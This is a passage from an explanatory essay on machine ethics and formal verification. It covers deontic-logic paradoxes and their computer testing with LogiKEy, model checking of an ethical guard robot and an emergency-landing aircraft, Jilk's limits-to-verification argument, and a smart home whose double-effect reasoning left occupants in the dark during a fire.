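4. If A is obligatory in a narrow context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either A holds there or the situation lies outside the narrow context.
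5. If something is obligatory in a wide context, it stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.

DDL also has two operators for obligations without an explicit condition. We can think of the situations open to Jones at the start as his potential situations, and those still open after he has settled on a course as his actual situations. A primary obligation is something on the list for the potential situations, and an actual obligation is something on the list for the actual ones. In both cases, it must also be possible to violate the obligation.

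The surgeon, Jones, faces four potential situations, since he either operates or doesn't, and either tells the patient or doesn't. The first three premises become O(s/⊤), O(t/s) and O(¬t/¬s), where ⊤ is any logical truth and so adds no condition. At the start, Jones ought to operate. By condition 4, it also ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient. He can do both, so by condition 3 he has a primary obligation to operate and tell the patient.

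Once Jones has settled on not operating, only two situations remain: he tells the patient or he stays silent. These are exactly the situations where ¬s holds, so O(¬t/¬s) puts silence on the list. Jones could still break this obligation by telling the patient, so it counts as an actual obligation. Operating is no longer an actual obligation because it has become impossible. The premises are consistent, and the two operators separate the two uses of "ought" that Hage identified. Having separate operators is essential here. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, an earlier article, argues that a conditional operator can't resolve Chisholm's paradox without tenses and a distinction between conditional and actual obligation.

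### Where the repair fails

DDL solves Chisholm's problem, but it has a serious flaw of its own. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved that if A is obligatory, then any unrelated B is obligatory given that A is false. For the surgeon, the argument goes as follows:

1. Jones ought to operate.
2. Jones ought to operate or tell the patient that he will. Conditions 4 and 5 together allow this step, which is the one in Ross's paradox.
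3. Given that he doesn't operate, Jones still ought to operate or tell the patient. This follows from condition 5, because he can still tell the patient.
4. Given that he doesn't operate, Jones ought to tell the patient. This follows from condition 2, because in this context telling the patient is the only way to meet the obligation in line 3.

Jones now has an actual obligation to tell the patient and another not to. The same argument works with "burn down the hospital" in place of "tell the patient". Kjos-Hanssen calls the result "patently absurd". But it isn't a contradiction, because condition 3 combines obligations only if they can be met together, so DDL allows conflicting obligations. A program that checked these premises for consistency would find no problem.

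This was the second such discovery. Kjos-Hanssen had described a related problem in a 1996 philosophy term paper, and Carmo and Jones responded by weakening the condition for combining obligations. The newer argument doesn't use that condition. Carmo and Jones published another revision in 2022, and Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found an anomaly in that one too.

The new anomaly concerns an exam with grades from A down to F. If James's grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both cases, it ought to be A or C. Under the revised logic, it follows that if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. This obligation persists when A is out of reach, because C is still possible. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be C, even though James could get a B.

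Kjos-Hanssen checked these results with the proof assistant Lean. He also proved that the strongest early version of the system, from 1997, has almost no content. In every finite model, either there are no obligations, or only what is unavoidable is obligatory, or exactly one situation is forbidden. This is hard to see from reading the axioms, which look plausible one at a time.

These flaws matter for machine ethics because other researchers have built on DDL. One project added Kant's rule about universal laws to DDL, and another used an extended version to check Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle.

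### LogiKEy

Finding such flaws by hand is slow. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for testing deontic logics by computer. Its first layer contains logics, such as SDL and DDL. The second contains ethical or legal theories written in one of those logics, and the third contains applications, such as software that checks a robot's planned actions. If an example at the second or third layer gives a bad result, the designer can change the theory or the logic.

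Writing a new theorem prover for every logic would take too long, so LogiKEy translates each one into classical higher-order logic (HOL), which can express general statements about properties and sets as well as about individual things. The translation, called a semantical embedding, treats a sentence as a property of situations. "Jones operates" becomes the property of being a situation in which Jones operates. For SDL, OP becomes the statement that every acceptable situation has the property P. Existing HOL provers can then search for proofs of deontic formulas, and a model finder called Nitpick can search for countermodels. One of the embeddings takes about thirty lines of code.

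An embedding is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent proved this for DDL on paper, but a paper proof doesn't guarantee that the code is free of bugs, as the LogiKEy paper acknowledges. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) describes an extension that begins to prove faithfulness inside Isabelle/HOL. It adds a second kind of embedding, which represents a logic's formulas as objects in their own right, to the kind that translates only their meaning. Proving faithfulness strengthens the evidence that the software follows the chosen logic, but has no bearing on whether that logic is a good one, since a faithful embedding of SDL still reproduces Chisholm's contradiction.

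### One regulation in four logics

LogiKEy's main test of rival logics comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It has the same structure as the surgeon's case:

- A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
- It ought to keep data that it has processed lawfully, for example because of a contract with the customer.
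- It has processed some data unlawfully.

Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, ran this example in SDL. The provers found a contradiction. They also proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase them, and that someone ought to kill the boss, a sentence added because it has nothing to do with data protection. When the researchers switched to DDL with the same rules, Nitpick found a model in which all the premises hold. The provers still derived the duty to erase the data, but Nitpick found countermodels to the other two conclusions.

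The result for SDL is conclusive, given that the rules really are consistent. The result for DDL is much weaker than it looks. A countermodel may be any situation that fits the premises, including one where killing the boss is impossible. Suppose one adds two obvious facts: it is possible to process data lawfully without erasing them, and it is possible to kill the boss without erasing any data. The five conditions of DDL then yield the murder after all:

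1. The company ought to process the data lawfully and not erase them. This follows from the first and third rules by condition 3.
2. It ought not to erase the data. This follows from line 1 by the step in Ross's paradox, which lets DDL weaken any obligation.
3. It ought to erase the data or kill the boss. This follows by the same step from its duty to erase them.
4. It ought to kill the boss and not erase the data. Lines 2 and 3 can be met together only in this way, so condition 3 applies.
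5. It ought to kill the boss. This weakens line 4.

Nitpick answered correctly, but the question left out facts that every reader takes for granted.

For the 2019 paper, Benzmüller and colleagues used a different logic, Lennart Åqvist's system E. It ranks situations from better to worse, and O(A/B) is true if A holds in all the best situations where B holds. The provers failed to derive a contradiction from the GDPR rules, and a duty to kill someone called Mary no longer followed. Adding the two obvious facts causes neither problem, because the situations can be ranked so that nobody kills anyone in the best ones.

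System E has other problems. It accepts Ross's inference, because if a statement is true in the best situations, so is that statement joined to any other by "or". It also has no separate operator for actual obligations. The best situation overall is the one where the surgeon operates and tells the patient, so his unconditional obligation is to tell, even if he won't operate. A robot needs a way to determine that it should use the obligation conditional on his not operating. Some dilemmas are also a problem, because a situation counts as best only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If James's two marriages are equally good, both can be best, and he ought to choose one of them. If they are the two leading options but can't be compared, no situation is best, and every obligation holds because only a best situation could make it false.

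In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre tried the example in a fourth logic, input/output logic, and also got the intended answers. This logic represents norms as explicit rules with a condition and a result, and doesn't give obligations truth values. The test therefore eliminates SDL but doesn't distinguish among the other three, although they disagree about what an obligation is. Some logics are also hard to test this way. When a master's student embedded a logic of agency related to Horty's, with time added, the model finder gave no answers, because that logic requires infinite models and the tool searches only finite ones.

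### Judging a logic by its verdicts

Every paradox here depends on a human judgement about what follows from an obligation. The computer proves that, in SDL, the premises imply that Smith ought to kill his neighbour, and a person then decides that the premises are acceptable and the conclusion is not. Nearly everyone agrees about the gentle murderer. There is less agreement about the burnt letter, and philosophers are divided about James's two promises. A paradox is strong evidence against a logic only if the judgement behind it is more secure than the logic's principles.

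Designers still choose the tests when a robot runs them. In computational meta-ethics, a robot would examine its own logic with theorem provers and model finders. Its designers might tell it to reject any logic that proves P → OP (whatever happens ought to happen) or OP → P (people always do what they ought), and to accept only a logic that proves OP → ¬O¬P. The robot could follow these instructions without human help, provided its searches terminate. But the last instruction excludes every logic that allows genuine dilemmas, so the designers have already decided for the robot whether such dilemmas are possible.

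Surviving all the known paradoxes does not show that a logic is right. DDL handled Chisholm's example but then failed on cases that nobody had tried before. Researchers who choose a deontic logic by testing it on paradoxes are relying on the kind of evidence that Bringsjord rejected for robots, but they have no better method at present. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre expect the search for a single best deontic logic to stay open for a long time, and new candidates continue to appear. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) still cites contrary-to-duty obligations as a reason for devising another system.

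LogiKEy's developers respond by letting users choose a logic for each application, and *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) does the same for language models. This is sensible for research, where the aim is to compare results. But a hospital robot has to run on one logic, so someone has to decide what it should report when the surgeon has put down his instruments: a duty to tell the patient, a duty to stay silent, or both.

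## Model checking the choices of a robot and an uncrewed aircraft

A machine can cope with broken rules without deriving obligations in a deontic logic. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues build machines that list the available options, note which ethical principles each would violate, and pick the least bad one. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) contrasts this design with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after a breach. In the design, every principle always applies, and the machine uses a ranking to choose which to violate when it cannot satisfy them all. It can therefore act even when it has no good options, and breaking a rule does not lead to a contradiction.

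They verify only the program that makes the machine's high-level decisions, called a rational agent. The agent stores statements about its surroundings, called beliefs, which may be false. Its rules select a plan when certain beliefs are present. Other software reads the sensors and moves the wheels or wings. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), recommend model checking for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and physical tests for the hardware. Model checking suits the agent because the agent deals with a small number of distinct cases. An autopilot has to handle a continuous range of speeds and heights, whereas the agent may need to record only whether the fuel has fallen below some threshold.

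### A robot that guards a person

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), describe a robot that tries to keep a person away from a hazard. They used two small humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. One robot played the person and walked straight towards an object without knowing whether it was dangerous. The other ran the ethical software and walked twice as fast.

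About once a second, the software goes through four steps:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, in this case walking to A or walking to B.
2. A simulator predicts how close the robot and the person would come to danger under each task.
3. If every task would let the person get too close, a planner adds three more, each of which sends the robot to a point on the person's path.
4. A decision module compares all the tasks and selects the best.

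The comparison follows Asimov's three laws, which Bremner and colleagues chose because they are simple and famous, not because they thought them right. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The program turns these into a list of measures and prefers whichever task does better on the first measure where the two differ:

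1. how far the person stays from danger;
2. how close the robot gets to the place where it was told to go;
3. how far the robot stays from danger;
4. a practical tie-break, which is a shorter walk if the person is already close to danger and a longer wait at the interception point if not.

Each law has a threshold, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal. In most of the experiments, the threshold for danger was 1.5 metres. A task that keeps the person 1.6 metres from the hazard therefore ties with one that keeps them 2.4 metres away, and the robot chooses between them according to its orders. So part of the robot's ethics consists of a few numbers in a settings file, as Bremner and colleagues acknowledge.

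In one trial, the person headed for A, the dangerous object, while the robot's own goal was B. Three of the robot's five possible tasks would have let the person get too close to A. Of the other two, the robot chose the one that was safer for itself, and blocked the person's path. In another trial, the person also ordered the robot to go to A. The robot disobeyed until the person had stopped, then walked to A.

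The experiments covered five situations. To cover the rest, the researchers translated the decision module automatically into a form that a model checker could run. The checker did not simulate any distances. It supplied the results of the comparisons directly, and for each law there are three possible results: task x is better, task y is better, or neither is. With two tasks, the three laws give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, which the tie-breaks then multiply. The checker explored 1,192 states and confirmed three properties in under a minute each. Whenever the robot selects x over y:

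- y is not better than x for the person's safety;
- if y is better for carrying out the order, then x is better for the person's safety;
- if y is better for the robot's own safety, then x is better for the person's safety or for carrying out the order.

Dennis and Fisher summarise the last of these by saying that the robot violates the third law only if every alternative violates the first or second. Strictly, each safer alternative only has to be worse under one of those two laws.

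Checking three tasks was much harder. They form three pairs, so the laws alone give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and the researchers stopped the search after a week. Many of these combinations could never occur, such as x being better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. In such a loop no task is best, so the robot selects nothing. The checker quickly found this counterexample when the researchers tested whether the robot always selects a task. The researchers then assumed that comparisons never form loops, and the checker confirmed each of the three properties in 64 to 76 hours, over 1,708,076 states. The assumption is safe here because the tasks are compared by distances and times, and comparisons of numbers cannot form loops. For an ethical code whose considerations do not reduce to numbers, the assumption would need a separate argument.

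A model checker also depends on someone writing down the right property. The paper's printed formula for the third law swaps the symbols for the person's safety and the robot's safety. It therefore describes what must hold if the robot selects x although y is better for the person. The robot never does that, so the formula is true whatever else the robot does. A checker would pass it, but the result would have no bearing on the third law. The swap is probably a misprint, because the paper's prose describes the right property, but the software could not have detected it.

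Dennis and Fisher state that this exercise did not validate the ethical preferences. A well-known gap in Asimov's laws is that they give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. The experiments did not test this case because they involved only one person.

### An aircraft in an emergency

The aircraft system uses ethical reasoning only as a last resort. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air, the legal rules for pilots. If no plan applies, or the available plans have failed, the agent gets new ones from a route planner, which labels each with the principles the plan might violate. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that the agent then picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

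There are four principles, in order from the most serious to the least:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

In the test scenario the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Dennis and Fisher list four possible sites:

| Landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
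| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |

In Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the agent compares two plans by finding the most serious principle that each violates and the other does not. It rejects the plan whose violation is worse or, if the two are equally serious, the plan with more violations of that seriousness. The road and the power-line field tie under this rule. The 2013 paper separates them by describing the risks in more detail. Both choices endanger infrastructure and break the rule against flying below 500 feet, but the field also has objects on the ground that the aircraft might hit. The aircraft therefore chooses the road.

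The model checker tried all fifteen combinations in which at least one of the four sites is available. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available. In a separate search, the researchers left the plans anonymous and tried every combination of violated principles to confirm that the agent always selects the least unethical plan.

A further search varied whether plans succeed. In the 2013 version, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming, so the agent tries a left turn, which breaks the rule. If that fails too, the agent returns to base, which risks a collision in the air, rather than making an emergency landing, which carries that risk and others. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property. It confirmed that whenever the selected plan violates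 a principle, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious.

This property is weaker than the agent's own rule. In the low-fuel case, an aircraft that chose the power lines over the road would still satisfy the property, because landing on the road also endangers infrastructure. Dennis and colleagues note that checking further properties of the same kind can show that the agent always picks the best plan.

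The search over anonymous plans checks the program against its ranking. The search over landing sites also checks the ranking against the researchers' own view of where an aircraft should land, which Dennis and Fisher regard as closer to validation. In one scenario from the 2013 paper, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into some lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The paper's prose ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed program numbers the principles in the opposite order and so, by the paper's stated convention, would send the aircraft straight ahead. The search over anonymous plans would not detect this mistake, because going straight ahead is the best plan under the reversed numbers, but someone who checked the scenario itself would see it at once.

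But four landing sites are not much validation. The scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, but the verdicts are the researchers' own, and the ranking is crude. The agent considers only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, so it would hit a substation and black out a town rather than land in a field with one sheep. The general ranking also treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, which means the aircraft should crash into a greenhouse if that would save its undercarriage. Yet in the brake-failure and low-fuel scenarios, damage to the aircraft is the least serious concern. A model checker can verify an agent that follows either order. Dennis and Fisher say it would not be enough for the people affected to approve the ranking either, because they may not foresee what it implies.

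### Harm and choice

Neither system comes with a proof that nobody gets hurt. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to prove a similar property for an earlier robot, that nobody would ever fall into a hole in the middle of a floor of five by five squares. In their model, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step, and the robot could save them by getting in their way. The checker could not confirm the property because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person, and the robot could not cross it. A second tool calculated that one person never fell and the other fell with probability 0.71875.

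The researchers could prove two narrower results. First, if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that person never falls into the hole. For the second result, they checked the decision-making component by itself, with four unnamed actions and every combination of predicted outcomes. It selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

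The following two requirements are easy to confuse:

- **Outcome:** the person is never harmed.
- **Choice:** the robot never picks a worse option when it believes that a better one is available.

Suppose a care-home resident is walking towards a wet floor. The robot predicts that she will slip unless it stops her. It has nothing more important to do, but it stays where it is. It has violated the choice requirement, even if she keeps her balance. Now suppose that the robot's camera does not detect the water. The robot stays where it is because it believes she is safe, and she slips and breaks her hip. This violates the outcome requirement but not the choice requirement.

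Both requirements are formally safety properties. A record that ends when the resident is hurt proves that the outcome requirement has failed, and a record of the robot's beliefs and selections up to the moment it passes over the better option proves that the choice requirement has failed. A model checker can examine all of the beliefs and selections without a model of wet floors, because they are data inside the program, whereas injuries happen in the world.

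Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for verifying a robot's choices rather than their outcomes. The first is that nobody can model the world precisely enough to know what every action will lead to. The second is that people judge one another by their choices. Someone who uses all the information they have and competently picks the safest option has behaved safely, even if the result is bad. Verifying choices also lets us distinguish a robot that knowingly does something dangerous from one that has made a mistake.

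But we also blame people who don't look where they are going. A robot with its camera unplugged has no beliefs about wet floors, so it can satisfy the choice requirement even while residents slip and fall. The requirement is therefore useful only alongside evidence from sensor tests that the robot detects what it should.

### Treating like cases alike

Another ethical requirement is to treat like cases alike. A single run of a system cannot show a violation of this requirement. Suppose an aircraft has to land in one of two fields, each with one farmer in it. It lands in the south field, where the poorer farmer is. Had the farmers swapped places, it would have landed in the north field. The two options are equally bad in both runs, so the aircraft never passes over a better one. The bias appears only when the runs are compared, because the number and position of the people are the same but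 the aircraft chooses the poorer farmer's field in each run.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed the mathematics for such comparisons. An ordinary property is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it can be a condition on all the system's runs taken together. For the aircraft, the condition might be:

For any two runs, if the morally relevant facts are the same in both, the aircraft makes the same choice in both.

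Clarkson and Schneider were concerned with computer security. For example, a program keeps a password secret if two runs with different passwords look the same to an outsider. They also extended the idea of safety to hyperproperties. The aircraft's condition is a safety hyperproperty because the beginnings of two runs are enough to prove a violation. The properties that the model checker confirmed for the robot and the aircraft each concern a single run, so they do not rule out bias when two options tie.

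Someone still has to specify which facts are morally relevant, and if wealth is one of them, the aircraft satisfies the condition. The condition is also too strict, since it forbids the aircraft from choosing between the fields by coin toss, which many people would consider fair. A better version would require the two farmers to face equal chances.

### Jilk's theorem

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that people who write about the safety of general AI should stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure". He begins with a proof that no general procedure can decide whether an agent always acts well:

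1. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and then it perceives something. The record so far is a history.
2. A code of conduct is a set G of good histories. The empty history is good, and an agent with a good history always has some action available that keeps it good. The code also has to forbid something.
3. An agent always acts well if, after any good history, its next action keeps the history in G whatever it perceives next.
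4. Some possible agents always act well, because a good action is always available. Others do not, because at least one history is bad and an agent could take the step that leads to it.
5. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how someone has written them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.
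6. Always acting well is a property of this kind, so no algorithm can decide it for every agent.

For example, given any computer program Q, we could build a care robot that runs one step of Q each minute and acts well unless Q finishes, when it gives a resident an overdose. This robot always acts well if and only if Q runs for ever. A procedure that could judge every robot could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

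Jilk calls the theorem unsurprising, and it is compatible with everything that Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues proved. It rules out a single procedure that works for all agents, but still allows proofs about particular agents, such as Jilk's example of an agent that never does anything. The theorem also does not apply to systems with a finite number of states, because a checker can visit every state and then stop. The robot's decision module became finite once the researchers replaced distances with comparisons, so their obstacle was the week of computing time rather than the theorem.

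Jilk's practical warnings matter more. Developers have to repeat a proof whenever they change the agent's code, and if the agent learns, the proof must cover everything it might learn. He suggests instead a filter that examines each proposed action and blocks the bad ones. Developers could verify the filter once and keep it while the agent changes. The guard robot's separate ethical layer is similar, although it also proposes actions. But a filter needs a moral code that a computer can apply to every case, and some good moral codes may not allow this. For instance, if an agent can build other agents, the filter would have to determine whether the new agents will always act well, a problem the theorem shows is unsolvable in general.

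### Verified intentions

Jilk's other objection is that, in designs with layers, such proofs concern the machine's intentions and not its actions. A robot could contain a small program whose only output is "I will do something good" or "I will do something bad". If its developers write the program so that it always outputs the first sentence, and prove that it does, the robot has provably good intentions, but its behaviour still depends entirely on the rest of the software. Jilk accepts that the approach of Fisher, Dennis and Webster is less trivial than this, but he thinks it makes verification manageable by "leaving out the hard part", which is how the machine interprets what it perceives and carries out what it decides.

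He illustrates the problem with the rule "never kill a human". A designer might list the ways of killing, but no list is complete, and a machine that gains from a death could find a method that isn't on it. If the designer writes "never cause a human's death" instead, the difficulty is then defining "cause".

Comparing the 2015 model of the hole with the earlier experiments on physical robots gives some idea of how much the other layers can matter. In the model, at least one of the two people survives every time, and both survive in about 28 per cent of cases. In the experiments, the rescuer saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to their crude model, in which the robot can reach any square in a single step. The proof about the decision-making component holds in both cases, but neither set of figures could have been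 predicted from it.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster had already conceded the main point. They write in their article that the guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its overall effects", and they assign the other layers to other methods. They aimed to supply evidence for certification, the process by which regulators approve aircraft and cars, which has never required certainty. Jilk allows that limited proofs can be useful in narrow and regulated domains, and an aircraft's landing routine is a good example of one. The two sides therefore disagree less than the objection suggests. Jilk's complaint about language is fair, however. The 2013 aircraft paper concludes that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The abstract of the 2016 article is more careful and includes a qualification about the agent's beliefs.

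Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, had reached a similar conclusion with a more general argument. Machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but it cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. In a passage about warfare that Jilk quotes, Brundage points out that whether an attack is lawful may depend on whether a building is a hospital or a woman is pregnant, and that neither humans nor machines may be able to settle such questions by an algorithm. The landing aircraft faces a civilian version of this problem. The proof relies on the route planner's label "empty field", and a child asleep in long grass would make that label false without changing the proof.

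Brundage adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. For example, a stalker could own an aircraft that always lands in the safest place. This objection is outside what Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues set out to prove, but it applies to anyone who assumes a verified machine is safe.

### Later systems

Recent work has extended these methods to systems that learn from data. In 2025, Priya and Rao proposed a deontic temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "always", to the deontic ones. A designer can use it to state that a system must always remain fair. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reports that Priya and Rao used automated theorem provers to test requirements of fairness and explainability on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend.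 Fairness often involves comparing how a system treats two people, so the value of such a proof depends heavily on how the formula expresses the comparison. Ghosh and Smith (2026) instead studied an uncrewed aircraft. They classified its actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and used model checking to study its behaviour when the context changes or other agents are present.

*Formal Raising* applies ranked principles to language models. Developers usually train a model first and correct its behaviour afterwards. Drechsler and Plump build on a proposal to teach values from the start of training, and they want to include explicit rules in that process. Their program gives each ethical property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, it finds the highest priority at which they violate different numbers of properties,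 then ranks the action with fewer violations at that priority first.

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. A truthful answer violates the property with priority 100, while a lie violates only the one with priority 50, so the program chooses the lie. The rule against lying needs no exception for this case, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that its rules do not settle the choice, so that a human can step in. Such a report would have been useful when the aircraft chose between the two farmers.

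So far the program only compares actions that someone has described to it, and using the results to train a language model is still a proposal. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the chosen rules and on how the program represents the world. Each action comes with labels such as "deliberate lie" or "endangers human life", and the program cannot check whether they are accurate. Labelling actions accurately is the part that Jilk called hard, and it is harder for a language model than for an aircraft, because the model would have to detect manipulation or a breach of privacy in ordinary conversation.

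The sample ranking also has odd consequences, although Drechsler and Plump offer it only as an illustration. The program counts how many properties an action violates, so an action that endangers one person ties with one that endangers a hundred. Non-discrimination is a strict rule, so it overrides everything else whenever some option satisfies it. Suppose a heatwave service has time to phone a hundred people, and calling the oldest first would save the most lives. If the designers count selection by age as discrimination, the program will choose to call people at random, even though more people will die.

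## A smart home that would not evacuate its occupants

A program can apply a moral principle correctly and still surprise the people who chose the principle. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program that controlled the lights in a house and could order an evacuation. If a fire broke out at night, the program was supposed to switch on the lights so that people could see their way out. It left them off because electricity has a small cost, and the program followed a principle that forbids using something bad as a means to something good.

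### The doctrine of double effect

The principle is called the doctrine of double effect, and philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The usual example is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Many people think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push someone in front of it to stop it. One person dies in each case, but in the second the rescue depends on the trolley hitting that person.

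In 1949 Joseph Mangan stated four conditions under which an action with both good and bad effects is permissible. The action must be good or indifferent in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a "proportionately grave reason" for allowing the bad effect.

### A model of the house

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) turned the doctrine into conditions that a computer can check. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agent", is a software library that can judge the same situation by several ethical principles. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt HERA as Juno, the system the smart home ran on. Juno works with a model checker and adjusts its values to the circumstances, such as nightfall.

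Dennis and Fisher's model of the house has six parts:

- **Actions:** turn on the lights; attempt an evacuation.
- **Background facts:** there is a fire; it is or is not daylight.
- **Consequences:** the lights are on; people can see; people leave; people are safe; the house is dangerous.
- **Mechanisms:** rules that determine which consequences occur.
- **Utilities:** −1 if the lights are on and +10 if people are safe. Nothing else has a stated utility, so it counts as 0.
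- **Intentions:** turning on the lights is meant to result in the lights being on, and the evacuation attempt is meant to result in people leaving.

With ∨ for "or", the mechanisms are:

- lights on := turn on lights
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

The printed model is simplified and has no rule for when the house is dangerous. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, supplies the obvious rule that a fire makes the house dangerous.

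The program uses but-for causation to decide whether one thing is a means to another. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program tests this by switching the supposed cause off, ignoring the mechanism that produced it, and recalculating everything that depends on it. If the lights are off at night, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a but-for cause of their safety.

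### The five conditions

HERA splits Mangan's condition about intentions in two, making five conditions. The table applies them to the printed model for a fire at night and a fire by day, when nobody needs the lights.

| Condition | Night: lights and evacuation | Day: evacuation only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Met (0) | Met (0) |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Broken (lights on, −1) | Met (people leave, 0) |
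| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Broken (−1 and 0) | Broken (0) |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Broken (lights on, then safety) | Met (nothing bad happens) |
| 5. The consequences add up to more than zero | Met (10 − 1 = 9) | Met (10) |

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, which does forbid the evacuation at night, but the model also breaks conditions 2 and 3. The house intends the lights to be on, which has negative utility. It intends nothing with positive utility, because safety, the model's only good consequence, is not listed as an aim of the evacuation. As printed, the model therefore also forbids the evacuation at noon, when the lights are irrelevant.

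The working program may not have had this extra fault. Dennis and colleagues realised that users would struggle to specify each action's goals, so they had Juno infer them. Juno counts a consequence as a goal of an action if the action causes it and it is on a list of goals for the whole system. In their example, the default list contains only safety. If the house had inferred its intentions this way, it would have intended safety but not the lights, and only condition 4 would have failed.

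None of the other options at night is permissible either. Turning on the lights without evacuating scores −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark gets nobody out and scores 0, as does doing nothing, and condition 5 requires more than 0. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default. The doctrine ruled out every option, including doing nothing, so it was the programmers' default that left people in a burning house. The aircraft that picks the least bad landing site does not have this problem, because it ranks its options instead of vetoing them.

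### Moving the cost

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to fix the model by treating resource use as an effect of the lights being on. The lights being on would then have a utility of 0, and a new consequence, "electricity used", would have a utility of −1. Making "electricity used" false in the model while the lights stay on does not trap anyone, so the bad consequence is no longer a means to safety. This satisfies condition 4. It also satisfies condition 2, since nothing intended is bad any more.

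But condition 3 still fails because the house intends nothing good. Someone also has to add safety to the aims of the evacuation. With both changes, the house passes all five conditions if condition 2 allows intended consequences with a utility of 0. HERA allows this, and so does Dennis and Fisher's wording, but their printed formula requires a utility greater than 0.

The version of the model in Dennis's talk needs a further repair because it also assigns a utility of −1 to people leaving the house, presumably for the inconvenience. Leaving is a but-for cause of safety, so condition 4 forbids evacuation even in daylight, and moving the cost of electricity makes no difference. The 2021 paper avoids this problem by setting the utility of leaving to 0 when there is a fire.

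### Where the fault lay

Dennis showed the example in a 2021 talk, but that year's paper omitted it, partly because its authors could not agree on how to resolve it. Dennis and Fisher do not report the arguments on each side. The disagreement is understandable, since one could reasonably blame the description of the house, the formalisation of the doctrine, or the doctrine itself.

Moving the negative utility to a downstream effect assumes that the case was described wrongly. This seems natural for electricity, but the same technique can make almost any action permissible. In one of HERA's test cases, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, and HERA forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. Suppose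 a programmer gives the false belief a utility of 0 and adds a downstream effect, "Mr Smith has been deceived", worth −1. The lie now passes all five conditions.

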